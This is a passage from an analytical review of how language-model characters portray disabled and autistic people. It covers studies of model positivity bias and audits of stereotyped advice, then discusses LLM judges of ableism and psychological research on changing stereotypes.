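Bombieri and colleagues made such a comparison for several disabilities, though not for Down syndrome. They used GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, to write simulated social-media posts. Each prompt described the writer either as a person with a disability or as a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. It also set one of six tasks, such as sharing the day's emotions or asking the community a question. Each model wrote 360 posts, ten for every combination of description and task.

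For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts from Reddit communities about disability. They kept only first-person posts by people who mentioned their own disability. They then used software to classify all the posts as positive or negative and check them for signs of depression.

| Author | Positive posts | Posts with signs of depression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 0% |
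| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.4% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral | Between the other two models | 0.3% |
| Reddit users | About 47% | 46.7% |

The software found no signs of depression in GPT-4o mini's posts, even though 60 of them were supposed to come from someone with depression. It may have missed some signs, though. One of Mixtral's posts mentions trouble getting out of bed and waves of hopelessness, yet the software found signs of depression in only one of the model's 360 posts. It may react to the raw style of many Reddit posts as well as to their content.

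The models were also much more likely to use words such as "community", "inclusion", "grateful" and "unique", while Reddit users more often wrote about pain, doctors, jobs and money. One Reddit user with autism described being "so close to a meltdown at all times". Gemini, playing an autistic person, mentioned problems with noise and bright light but added, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents".

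Using Reddit posts probably exaggerates the contrast. People often go to these communities when they need help, and about a sixth of the posts came from a community for depression. The models had to introduce themselves, which usually calls for a friendlier tone. The real posts are evidence that disabled people sometimes write about misery and frustration, but not that about half of what they say is negative. A fairer comparison would use posts in which real people introduce themselves.

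The models were also almost always positive when they played simply "a person", so their cheerfulness is not specific to disability, but they told different kinds of stories. GPT-4o mini's "person" went for a hike and had avocado toast with friends. Its blind character wrote about a "journey" with challenges that had opened up "incredible experiences". Bombieri and colleagues describe a typical progression in the disabled characters' posts from challenge through growth to acceptance. This progression was largely missing when the models played a person without a stated disability.

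This is better evidence of idealisation than the comparison with Reddit, since the same models wrote both sets of posts. The disabled characters' most distinctive words included "strength", "victory" and "proud", but 39% of their distinctive words had negative associations, compared with 21% for the other characters. The models did mention hardship, but usually as the first part of an inspiring story.

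The researchers' claim that models associate careers more with non-disabled people has weaker support. "Profession", "productivity" and "career" were more typical of the posts by "a person", but the list of work-related words also includes "wait", "relevant" and "status", and "status" appeared in one of the prompts for "a person". The prompts for the disabled characters also named a disability, which, even without any bias, would leave less room in a short post for work or sunsets.

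Bombieri and colleagues think the positivity probably comes from training that discourages models from producing offensive or distressing text. They did not test this explanation or ask disabled people to judge the posts, and they used models from 2024 or earlier.

Persona-L runs on GPT-4o mini, so some of the cheerfulness that caregivers noticed probably comes from the model. The success stories, the focus on abilities and the prompts about being "passionate" may add to it. Nobody has separated these causes. Developers could do so by giving the same character a neutral prompt, then a less selective set of stories, and checking after each change how often it expressed frustration or disappointment.

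### How a flattering stereotype lowers expectations

People judge how kind others are separately from how capable they are, so someone can describe people with Down syndrome as lovely without expecting much of them. Schell, Kleen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre‐service teachers' explicit and implicit stereotypes towards pupils*, describe earlier research in which trainee teachers rated pupils with Down syndrome as warm-hearted and good-natured, but also as dependent, low-achieving and even stupid. In their own study, they asked 76 trainee teachers in Germany what "most people think" of such pupils. The answers measure what the teachers think the common stereotype is, which may not be what they believe themselves.

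*Tracking Subtle Stereotypes of Children with Trisomy 21* (Enea-Drapeau, Carlier and Huguet, 2012) found a similar mixture of favourable and unfavourable views. (Trisomy 21 is another name for Down syndrome.) The researchers showed photographs of children to three groups of adults, 165 people in all, a third of whom were professional caregivers. When asked directly, all three groups rated the children with Down syndrome higher on positive traits than on negative ones. The researchers also timed participants as they sorted faces and words using two keys. Participants were faster when faces with Down syndrome shared a key with negative words than when they shared one with positive words.

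Caregivers showed this pattern too, though less strongly. The timing task measures how readily people associate a group with good or bad words, not how they would treat a particular child. But Enea-Drapeau and colleagues cite an American survey in which only 45% of adults supported teaching pupils with Down syndrome in regular classes, and about a third of adolescents were unwilling to work with such a pupil on a class project.

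People who do not work with people with Down syndrome also seem to expect less of them. In *Implicit theories concerning the intelligence of individuals with Down syndrome*, non-professionals rated people with Down syndrome as less intelligent than professionals did (3.62 compared with 4.28) and less able to learn (4.42 compared with 5.19). Experience may not explain the whole difference, because people who expect little of the group may be less likely to choose such work. Either way, a designer like Jane may start with expectations that are too low, and a character that is merely friendly would do little to raise them.

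Constant cheerfulness can even make things worse, because people associate it with children. Wu and colleagues' participants said that others treated adults with Down syndrome like children. A doctor spoke to one woman's 32-year-old son in a high-pitched voice, as if to a baby. When the son ordered a whiskey, the server asked his family whether he was allowed to have it. A character who is delighted by everything fits this childlike stereotype much better than one who is bored at work or annoyed with his brother.

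Such a character also seems to need very little. If Emily loves her job as it is, a designer has no reason to ask whether she wants a promotion, better pay or a different manager. The product manager in the first study noticed this problem when she asked for a character who complained. Real people with Down syndrome may complain about these things, and a user who expects them to be cheerful could mistake a reasonable complaint for bad behaviour.

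Low expectations can limit what people get to learn. The occupational therapist said that schools often keep pupils with Down syndrome on the alphabet and simple counting because staff assume that is their level. A colleague had told her there was no point in teaching these pupils a science topic they wouldn't understand. Another participant described a relative who pretended to be helpless with new aides because he knew they assumed he couldn't do anything. Any aide who believed him would have taken his behavior as evidence that the assumption was right.

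These accounts explain how a positive stereotype could do harm, but they do not show that talking to a cheerful character lowers anyone's expectations. The effect is also hard to predict because Persona-L's characters speak more fluently than many people with Down syndrome. After talking to Emily, a designer might write instructions that are too difficult for many users and still underestimate how much those users want from a job. Neither study of Persona-L measured designers' expectations of people with Down syndrome before and after the chat.

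## Measuring stereotypes in what a character says

Persona-L's detector checks one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect that a character never complains. A developer can find patterns like this before release by sending the character the same messages many times and counting how often they appear. These counts need to be compared with those for other characters, because a model may behave the same way whoever it is playing. In Rizvi and colleagues' experiment, for example, models made Reddit sentences more positive when rewriting them as an autistic person, but they did so almost as much when writing as a neurotypical person.

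### Twelve stereotypes turned into dilemmas

A large audit of advice to users shows how such a comparison can work. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Caleb Wohn and colleagues asked language models to settle everyday dilemmas, sometimes mentioning that the person asking was autistic. The audit had six steps:

1. The researchers collected 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier studies, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous, unemotional or uninterested in romance.
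2. They wrote a dilemma with two options for each stereotype. For introversion, a tired employee asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest.
3. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype.
4. To check that a dilemma was sensitive to the trait, the researchers added a sentence such as "I have poor social skills" or its opposite and looked for a change in the advice.
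5. They replaced that sentence with a statement that the user was autistic, in one of five wordings, or with nothing.
6. They checked whether the dilemmas in which the trait changed the advice most were also the ones in which autism did.

The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model answered every dilemma ten times under each of the four conditions, giving about 345,000 replies in total.

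A dilemma can reveal a stereotype only if stating the trait changes the advice. Stating it changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Stating that the user was autistic changed the advice in 36 combinations.

Mentioning autism had the largest effect on advice about invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline 15.5% of the time when they did not mention autism and 74.4% of the time when they did. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining when users mentioned autism. Most also steered autistic users towards familiar choices and away from dates and confrontations. DeepSeek-V3 was nearly four times as likely to recommend the familiar option when users mentioned autism.

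The models' advice hardly changed in the dilemmas about low intelligence, in which someone doubts they are smart enough to solve a problem at work and wonders whether to pass it to a colleague. There was therefore little sign that the models stereotyped autistic users as less intelligent, at least in this situation.

Wohn and colleagues measured the size of each change with this formula:

gap = difference between the two percentages / the larger percentage

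For Claude's advice to decline, the gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79. If the researcher counts advice to accept instead, which fell from 84.5% without disclosure to 25.6% with it, the gap is 0.70. The choice of option matters far more when one kind of advice is rare. A rise from 5% to 10% gives a gap of 0.50, but the matching fall from 95% to 90% in the other option gives only 0.05. Researchers who use this method should publish both percentages as well as the gap.

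The 12 stereotypes explain only part of the change. Each model's average correlation in the sixth step was between 0.01 and 0.33. A model might advise an autistic user against confronting a stranger because it associates autism with danger, or because the confrontation could cause the user stress. The models also had to choose one of two options, so none could suggest a compromise, such as going along for a single drink.

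### Supportive or patronising?

Wohn, who is autistic, interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States about some of these results. They disagreed about whether the cautious advice was helpful. P8 appreciated it because being pushed into things could lead to burnout. P4 found it restrictive: "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." When a model advised against asking someone out, P9 was furious, while P11 thought the advice made some sense. A few people found the caution helpful in one example and patronising in another.

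Wohn and colleagues do not report how many of the 11 participants took each side, and proportions from such a small sample would mean little. The disagreement still matters for any audit, because a count can show that a model treats autistic people differently but not whether they would object.

The participants also judged the models more kindly after reading their reasons. P5 saw a chart of the results and assumed the reasoning was condescending, then read an explanation about the user's comfort and decided that this first impression had been too negative. A developer who reads a few transcripts could be reassured in the same way, because advice to skip one party sounds considerate. The developer would have to count the recommendations to see that Claude 3.5 Haiku advised skipping three-quarters of the parties.

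### Turning the method on a character

A developer could adapt this audit for a character like NeuroBridge's Julia. They would first need to define each behaviour precisely enough that two people would count it the same way. A literal misreading could be any reply that acts on the wrong meaning, such as one that treats the "chip" on a colleague's shoulder as a real object. The question "Do you mean a grudge or an actual chip?" belongs in a separate category, because it shows that Julia knows both meanings and because NeuroBridge's autistic advisers recommended such questions. A request for help might count only when, according to her profile, Julia can do the task alone. Signs of competence could include solving a problem or correcting the user's mistake.

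The developer then writes a fixed set of messages that give Julia a chance to show each behaviour. Some should contain figures of speech and others should ask about machine learning, so that the audit covers more than what she finds hard.

The developer next creates several versions of Julia with the same name, age, job and interests, describing her as autistic in one profile, mentioning no condition in another, and describing her as left-handed in a third as a neutral comparison. Like Wohn and colleagues, the developer should try several wordings of the label. The real Julia's prompt specifies only a style, so for her the developer would compare versions with and without that instruction.

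Before comparing these versions, the developer should check that the messages work, for example by telling the model that Julia takes figures of speech literally, then that she loves wordplay. If she misreads equally often both times, the messages or the definition need changing. The developer then removes any mention of the condition from the transcripts and shuffles them, so that the person counting does not know which version of Julia they are reading.

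The results might look like this. **All the numbers are invented.** Each version of Julia gives 200 replies to figures of speech and 200 to machine-learning problems.

| Behaviour | No condition stated | Left-handed | Autistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads a figure of speech | 4 of 200 | 5 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| Asks which meaning the user intends | 22 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 61 of 200 |
| Asks for help with a task she can do | 10 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
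| Solves the problem | 150 of 200 | 148 of 200 | 147 of 200 |

In this example, the autistic Julia solves problems about as often as the others but asks for help far more. The model has made her seem dependent without making her less able, which a developer who counted only correct answers would have missed. The left-handed Julia does not ask for help far more often, so adding a label is not enough to cause this effect.

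The developer still has to decide which differences are stereotypes. A character who asks more clarifying questions might be realistic, but the research on figurative language gives much less support for a fluent engineer who misreads 29% of idioms. Ideally, the developer would agree on acceptable ranges with autistic advisers before seeing the results, because almost any number can seem reasonable afterwards.

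The table also shows how many replies an audit needs. Requests for help rise by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the increase is clear. The rate of solved problems falls by 1.5 points, but the margin is about 9 points, so the autistic Julia's true rate could be 10 points lower. These margins assume 200 independent replies. If the developer sent 20 messages ten times each, many replies would be near-copies and the true margins would be wider. The same caution applies to Wohn and colleagues' significance tests, because the 1,200 replies behind each percentage came from 120 dilemmas, but the effect on invitations is too large to be explained by this repetition.

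An audit like this finds only the behaviours that someone thought to count. To look for others, a developer could adapt a method from *On Speakers' Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots*. Hoehn, Philippy and Andre (2025) trained software to tell whether a reply came from a prompt in which a neurodivergent user had disclosed their identity, and it succeeded for all four models they tested. The developer could train similar software on the two Julias and read the replies it found easiest to tell apart. People would still have to decide which differences mattered.

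### Can a model do the counting?

Someone has to read 1,200 replies for the hypothetical audit, and a new set whenever the prompt or the model changes. Many developers will want to use another language model for this. Studies of how well models recognise ableism suggest developers should check the results carefully.

For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences from Reddit, most of them about autism. Three students from a trained group of nine judged whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people. Four small language models then did the same task. Their agreement with the students averaged 0.09, barely above chance. But the students' agreement with each other was only 0.25, so there was no single human opinion for the models to match.

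The models also tended to label sentences as ableist when they were not. Llama 3 flagged 42 sentences that the students had unanimously considered harmless, and 29 of these came from discussions within the autistic community. Some sentences contained words like "burden" or "harm" but used them to criticise prejudice. A model that makes this error when judging characters might penalise one for complaining about how people treat her.

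A follow-up, *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), found that such models also missed stereotypes expressed without obviously negative words. They accepted descriptions of autism as a "deficit" or "illness" even after being given 58 examples that people had labelled as ableist. One test sentence compared talking to neurotypical people to "playing a game of chess with a color I cannot see". Only one of the four models recognised this as figurative, so the other three would be poor judges of whether Julia had misread a metaphor.

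Larger models have different problems. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) asked 130 disabled people and four language models to rate 200 social-media comments, most of them ableist. Some of the largest disagreements were over compliments. Disabled people rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.67 out of 10, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. A developer testing an autistic character who is brilliant at everything would need a judge that detects this kind of stereotype.

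In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) repeated the exercise with 100 of these comments and mostly newer models. The table gives the average ableism ratings for the ableist comments.

| Rater | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled people in the US | 7.15 | 6.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 7.73 | 8.98 |
| Gemini Flash, then Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.49 | 9.32 |
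| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 3.7 Sonnet | 8.23 | 8.32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 7.61 |

The second study used a slightly different scale and fewer comments, so small changes between the columns mean little. But Gemini went from rating comments as much less ableist than disabled people did to rating them as much more ableist. A developer who had corrected for the first error would have made the second one worse. All the models in the second study were also more tolerant of ableist comments in Hindi than in English. Developers therefore need to recheck a judge whenever its model or the language changes.

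*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports more encouraging results from short stories about disabled characters, which are closer to a character's replies than hostile comments are. GPT-4o marked ableist phrases in each story, explained the problem and suggested a correction. The researchers compiled a second set of notes from the comments of disabled people. More than 100 other disabled people then reviewed both sets, believing that an AI had written them all. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time. Overall, 44% preferred GPT-4o's notes and 23% preferred the human ones.

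This shows that GPT-4o can write notes that many disabled people accept, but the participants saw its explanations before judging them. One participant did not find the story ableist until they read the AI's notes. Participants may also have preferred GPT-4o's notes largely for their clear, consistent style. Agreement was lower for the stories about autistic, blind and Deaf characters, so success with one disability may not carry over to another.

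Models seem to be better judges when the question is specific. Gupta and Buryi had two models judge 576 replies to neurodivergent users. The judges agreed well, at about 0.8, on whether a reply encouraged people to hide their traits, but their agreement on stereotyping was −0.03, no better than chance. Gupta and Buryi suggest that the replies contained too little stereotyping to measure. This is possible, because a few differences can sharply lower the agreement figure when nearly every score is zero. But because the judges didn't agree on what counts as a stereotype, their scores are weak evidence that stereotyping was rare.

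The judges in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had narrower tasks, comparing texts and checking particular passages, and they agreed closely with trained human annotators. In the study of simulated pupils by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the model raters' scores were also close to those of five psychologists when both used a standard ADHD questionnaire to score 20 accounts of a working day. For judging Julia's replies, "Does this reply act on the literal meaning? Quote the words" is therefore a better instruction than "Is this reply stereotyped?"

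*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping by language models, checked its judge, GPT-5.4 mini, in a way that a developer could copy. Two researchers labelled 150 replies by hand, and they agreed with the judge nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The judge also labelled 200 replies twice and gave 188 of them the same stereotype label both times. At that rate, 12 of every 200 labels in the invented audit would change on a second reading, far more than the three solved problems that separate the autistic Julia from the one with no stated condition. For a disabled character, some of the people labelling replies by hand should belong to the group the character portrays, because researchers and a model can miss the same stereotypes.

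### Why short tests can mislead

A character may behave differently later in a conversation than in its first reply, as the simulated pupils with ADHD did. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used newer models than most of the studies above, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The raters scored ADHD-like behaviour from 0 to 36. Between the first and last thirds of a free nine-turn conversation, scores fell by 4.0 points for pupils with high levels of symptoms and by 2.8 for those with moderate levels. With fixed questions, scores fell by only 0.1 for both groups.

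An audit that stopped after three turns would have overestimated how much of this behaviour users would see later. Other behaviours might become more common, for instance if the conversation turned to the character's diagnosis. Conversations on companion apps can also run much longer than nine turns, and the trend may not continue at the same rate.

The drop could occur even if the model stayed in character. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that a free conversation may move away from subjects that bring out problems with attention. For example, a pupil who is talking about lunch has little opportunity to lose their homework. An audit should therefore count opportunities for a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If Julia misread three of ten idioms early on and one of three later, she would have made fewer misreadings at almost the same rate.

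Fixed questions give every character the same opportunity to show stereotyped behaviour, but they can also prompt that behaviour. One question for the simulated pupils was about group work and whether they experienced "any challenges in working with others". Many pupils without ADHD would describe a difficulty if asked this. A developer could use fixed questions to compare versions of a character, then check free conversations to see what users are likely to encounter.

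Asking a character about itself is an unreliable way to measure stereotypes. When the prompt said only "You are a student", the models scored an average of 18.2 out of 36 on the ADHD questionnaire, almost the same as characters with moderate symptoms (18.0). But when raters scored the characters' accounts of a school day, the ordinary students received 4.4 and those with moderate symptoms received 16.6.

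One conversation is not enough to judge a character either. Scores varied much more for pupils with moderate symptoms than for those with high levels of symptoms, partly because the portrayals of moderate symptoms differed between models and prompts. A developer may therefore need more test runs for a character with moderate symptoms than for one with high levels.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that stability can also do harm, because consistency can make a stereotype more believable. Suppose a user explains the phrase "a chip on her shoulder" to Julia, and she misreads it six turns later. She would pass a test of stability, but the user could reasonably conclude that she cannot learn.

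## Changing the design and testing its effect on users

An audit might show that Julia misreads too many idioms, but not which change would give users a fairer view of autistic people. Haroon and colleagues, their participants and other researchers have suggested several changes, but hardly anyone has tested them on users.

### Changing what the character does

Adding ordinary turns between the difficult ones would make misunderstandings a smaller share of what users see Julia do. Haroon and colleagues dropped such turns to save time in a ninety-minute laboratory session. Time matters less in an app that people use for ten minutes a day, as they did with Holly. Ordinary turns could also be shorter because they need no feedback.

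Julia could use these turns to show what she is good at. Someone who has just watched her find a fault in their code has less reason to interpret a literal question as a sign of low ability. The best evidence for this is that students who worked with Holly rated her as more intelligent. Haroon and colleagues also suggest setting conversations within particular relationships, such as teacher and student, and in their example the AI plays the student. Making the autistic character the teacher would take almost no extra work and would give her knowledge that the user needs.

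P9 thought an occasional metaphor would also help, though beginners might mistake it for a software fault. Julia could prevent this by explaining that she uses the phrases she knows and asks about the ones she doesn't.

Changes to the feedback are also meant to influence the user's interpretation. P9 wanted the feedback to present literal reading more firmly as a difference. It already does so to some extent, since Mark reads, "Because people have different communication styles, Julia sought clarification." P10 presumably saw similar lines but still had a low opinion of the character. Explaining the ambiguity may be more effective. P11 said that a warning about figurative language alone would have left them asking why, whereas an example of the other reading showed them what the character was thinking.

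The NeuroWise experiment offers some support, because users who received explanations along with other kinds of help became less inclined to expect autistic people to do all the adapting, though the other help may have caused this change. Park and colleagues propose that developers build the idea of the double empathy problem into language models. In NeuroBridge, this could mean that Julia sometimes admits her own message was unclear, which might also have annoyed P12 less.

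New feedback is easy to write, but it could make users generalize more about autistic people. For example, "Autistic people read this differently" justifies Julia's reading by attributing it to the whole group. A safer version might explain that the question has two meanings, and that some autistic people would check which one the user meant while others would just answer.

### When people treat someone as an exception

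If a literal-minded Julia can lower opinions of autistic people, a brilliant and witty one might raise them. Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) similarly propose reducing prejudice in general with AI characters that belong to a group and contradict stereotypes about it. However, people can admire such a character but see her as an exception to the group, which psychologists call subtyping.

In 1983, Weber and Crocker compared three accounts of how stereotypes change. In the bookkeeping account, people adjust the stereotype a little with every relevant case. In the conversion account, one dramatic case can overturn it. In the subtyping account, people assign those who don't fit the stereotype to a separate category and leave the stereotype mostly unchanged.

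The researchers gave participants descriptions of lawyers that included traits at odds with the stereotype. Everyone received the same amount of contradictory evidence, but for some it was concentrated in a few very unusual lawyers, and for others it was spread over many. Stereotypes remained stronger when the evidence was concentrated. Bookkeeping alone can't explain this result, because the arrangement would then have made no difference. The result also counts against conversion, which would have given the unusual few more effect. A further experiment suggested that people saw the dramatic exceptions as unrepresentative of lawyers.

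*A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change* (Spicer and Sanborn, 2017) extended the test to 90 lawyers. The 116 students estimated how many lawyers in 100 had various traits, and repeated the estimates as they read. Students who saw the contradictory traits spread out gave higher estimates for traits such as "lazy" and "messy", but their estimates for stereotypical traits such as "intelligent" were not reliably lower. The effect of the arrangement seemed to shrink as students read more, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Subtyping therefore seems to be a modest obstacle to changing stereotypes, and more examples might reduce it.

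This gives designers a reason to spread departures from the stereotype across several characters. Four characters who each depart from it in one respect are harder to dismiss as exceptions than one who writes poetry, runs a company and never misses a joke. A single character could still help if she departs from the stereotype only moderately, like an engineer who asks what ambiguous questions mean but understands most everyday idioms.

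Such a character would also be more accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues told their chatbots to play typical opponents instead of surprising ones, reasoning that even an accurate portrayal would contradict an exaggerated stereotype. Their analysis of the conversations found that these chatbots and the ones that discussed pets differed more in how informative they were than in how friendly they were. Making Julia friendlier may therefore achieve less than making her replies more informative about how people like her understand language.

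Subtyping also does more to preserve a stereotype than to protect the people it describes, because a user who already suspects that autistic people are slow has no reason to treat a confused Julia as an exception. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, a review by Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues of research on face-to-face meetings, found that negative contact had more influence than positive contact, especially when people had the opportunity and motivation to avoid it. Users of a role-play app can leave whenever they like, so one irritating conversation may be the only one they have.

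### Several characters who differ

Participants in the NeuroBridge study suggested adding characters with other communication styles. This addresses the last step, in which users generalize from one character to the whole group, because a user who has met four different autistic characters cannot easily assume that all autistic people talk like one of them.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments on ethnic prejudice. In the first experiment of *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination* (Brauer and Er-rafiy, 2011), French students looked for spelling mistakes in a travel journal about Morocco. One version described "the Moroccans" as a single group, while the other mentioned subgroups such as farmers, working women and older people. Other readers had judged the two versions equally flattering. Two weeks later, students who had read about the subgroups saw more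 differences among Moroccans than the other students did, and averaged 9.2 rather than 13.0 on a prejudice scale from 1 to 28.

This gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations is surprisingly large for a spelling exercise. Differences between classes could account for part of it, because the researchers assigned four whole classes to the two texts instead of assigning the 63 students individually. The study also had no neutral text for comparison, so it is possible that the journal about "the Moroccans" increased prejudice and that showing variety only avoided this harm. That would still be useful to a developer choosing between one literal character and several different ones.

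A second experiment changed only how varied the group was, keeping its average the same. Groups of three French women exchanged answers to a workplace questionnaire with what they believed were three Chinese students next door. When the Chinese students' answers varied, the women shared imaginary money and equipment with them more fairly, but were no more eager to meet or work with them.

Brauer and Er-rafiy also made a poster of 12 Arab people, with details such as "Mounir, 24 years, loves fast cars". On average, the details made the people neither very likeable nor very dislikeable. Students who had seen this poster were more willing to help an Arab woman who dropped the contents of her purse. Stanford SPARQ's *Seeing Diversity Lessens Discrimination* explains that the method often works best with both good and bad traits, because purely positive descriptions make people suspicious and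 the group seem more uniform. A varied set of disabled characters should therefore include someone lazy or bad-tempered, as the designer who tried Persona-L wanted.

However, a later video based on the idea did not reduce prejudice in either of the two preregistered experiments reported in *Perceived Variability as a Video-Media Prejudice Reduction Intervention* (Hsieh, Faulkner and Wickes, 2022). People who perceived more variety in the group tended to be less prejudiced, but the link was weak, particularly in the larger experiment.

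These studies measured dislike and unfair treatment, whereas P10's remark was about ability. Brauer and Er-rafiy argue that perceiving variety in a group almost automatically weakens stereotypes, because the more people think its members differ on a trait, the less they can associate that trait with the group. But a user could believe that autistic people's comprehension varies a lot and is still poor on average. Variety would make that user less certain about the comprehension of the next autistic person they met, but wouldn't raise their expectations.

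Several characters also take more work than one, because each needs its own sample messages and its own review by autistic advisers. The user has less time with each, and the model may make them too similar. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 profiles, each with 26 details such as age, politics and hobbies. The models tended to use the most stereotypical details and ignore the rest. On a personality questionnaire, the characters mostly fell into clusters, while real people's answers were more evenly spread. Adding more profiles did not solve the problem.

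But the models that followed their profiles most faithfully exaggerated the traits in them. Their characters with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, whereas a difference of two would be huge between groups of real people. A developer who asked one of these models for a "very literal" character and a "not very literal" one might get two caricatures.

Xiao and colleagues tested openly available and role-play models, so the best current models may do better. A training platform also needs only a handful of characters, so its developers can write the differences between them into the sample messages by hand. They should still audit the results, because four characters with different names who all misread the same idioms would strengthen the stereotype.

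### Real accounts, primers and discussions

Participants also wanted each scenario to include something like a citation, such as a link to a Reddit thread or a first-hand account by an autistic person. This would help users check whether the character's behaviour is typical before they assume it applies to autistic people in general. The main work would be finding good accounts and replacing dead links.

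The choice of links matters more than their number. If a scenario shows Julia puzzled by a fire emoji, the obvious account to link to is one by an autistic person who is also puzzled by it. Users would then trust the scenario more without learning that anyone disagrees. To show that autistic people differ, developers would have to include someone autistic who uses the emoji constantly and thinks the scenario is silly. They would also need to record how many users open the links, since the accounts can't correct a user's impression unless the user reads them.

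A primer, a short introduction to autism that users read first, is even easier to add. Some participants thought it would make them more confident and better able to judge the simulation critically. The primer could explain that many autistic people understand figures of speech and that the exercise contains far more misunderstandings than an ordinary chat.

Users may forget such warnings once they meet a vivid example. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* describes a 1980 experiment by Hamill and colleagues in which people read a story about someone who abused the welfare system. Their attitudes towards welfare became less favourable whether the researchers had told them that this person was typical or atypical. A line at the top of the screen saying that autistic people differ from one another might have as little effect. P12 also objected that reading material in general can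 make people think they know what to do when they have never tried it. A badly written primer can do harm, as the textbook extract on autism did in one of the fiction experiments.

Haroon and colleagues also suggest an online discussion with other users or with autistic or expert moderators. A moderator could hear someone say that Julia seemed a bit slow and respond to that belief, which neither a link nor a primer can do. Ma and Mak's few studies of disability simulations showed no clear benefit from discussions. Discussion is also the most expensive remedy, because moderators must be paid and trained. Autistic moderators would have to listen to strangers' opinions of their intelligence, and some users might keep quiet out of politeness.

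### Should anyone simulate disabled people?

If autistic moderators will be present anyway, users could talk to them instead of to Julia. Beckefeld and Detjen avoided role-play partly because people can mistake an approximation for lived experience and simulations can give designers' interpretations too much weight. They say even their own tool cannot replace the participation of real people.

Paid autistic conversation partners would differ from one another without anyone having to write the differences, and they could tell a user that a question was confusing or that the exercise had underestimated them. If one of them misunderstood an idiom, the misunderstanding would be real. The money would also go to the people whose lives the exercise is about.

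Recordings are cheaper, because a developer pays each person once. Several autistic adults could film their reactions to the same ambiguous message, and the user would see straight away that some were puzzled and others weren't. But users couldn't get answers to questions nobody had anticipated. NeuroBridge's first version had a set topic and ready-made messages, which would have suited recordings well. Pilot users wanted to choose the topic and write their own messages, and participants in the main study valued the resulting personalised format.

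One argument for simulation is that a chatbot can train many people at once. A thousand ninety-minute sessions with human partners would take 1,500 hours of the partners' time, while a chatbot can hold all of them on the same evening. However, a chatbot can also repeat the same mistake to every trainee, whereas one partner's odd remark reaches only a few people.

The safety argument is stronger. Beginners say clumsy things, but they hurt nobody when they practise on Julia. P7, who grew up with an autistic sister, said that real conversations could quickly get out of control, while the simulation kept him on "guardrails". Simulation could also reduce the burden on disabled people, who often have to explain themselves to strangers without pay. Proper pay would reduce this burden too, though some people would not want beginners to test their comprehension for any amount of money.

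Some people may also talk to a chatbot when they would avoid a person. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked Americans to choose between talking about immigration with a political opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death. They varied the time spent thinking about death until each participant found the two options equally unpleasant. On average, talking to a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent.

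Talking to a chatbot can also make people more willing to talk to a person. In another of their experiments, 67% of people who had just talked to a simulated political opponent chose to talk to a real one rather than think about death, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. The increase is small, and political opponents are a special case, since few people would choose thinking about death over talking to an autistic colleague. But the result counts against the fear that simulated contact will necessarily replace real contact.

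The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Rewriting an ambiguous message takes practice, and a chatbot can provide plenty of it without tiring anyone. Learning what autistic people are like requires information that the chatbot doesn't have unless someone supplies it. A reasonable approach would use Julia for practice in rewriting messages and real people, live or recorded, for learning about autistic people, without presenting Julia as an example of them.

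### What an advisory board can catch

An advisory board is best at checking the character's behaviour. The advisers suggested Julia's clarifying question, which neurotypical developers could easily have missed. A board can also object to a patronising tone, an implausible misunderstanding or an outdated word.

Rare faults are harder for a few people to find, so an audit is the better tool for catching them. If each of NeuroBridge's three advisers went through four scenarios twice, they saw 24 exchanges in total. A fault that occurs in one in 50 exchanges would not appear in any of those 24 about 62% of the time (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62). The advisers may have seen more exchanges, but thousands of users would see far more.

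A board's advice also depends on who its members are. Haroon and colleagues found their three students through existing contacts. These advisers could judge a fluent character with a technical hobby much better than one who rarely speaks or has an intellectual disability. More members would help, but no board can represent every way of being autistic.

A board has even more trouble predicting what beginners will conclude. The advisers knew from their own lives that a person can take a phrase literally and still be intelligent, so Julia's question would not have made them doubt her ability. P10 did not know this. Haroon and colleagues also ran five pilot studies with neurotypical users, but the changes they report from these studies concerned topics, messages and length. The researchers could also have asked the pilot users what they now believed autistic people find difficult.

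### The missing trial

Researchers would need a randomised trial to find out whether a literal-minded character lowers opinions of autistic people, and whether a varied set of characters avoids this. The participants should be neurotypical adults who rarely deal with autistic people, recruited from more than one university.

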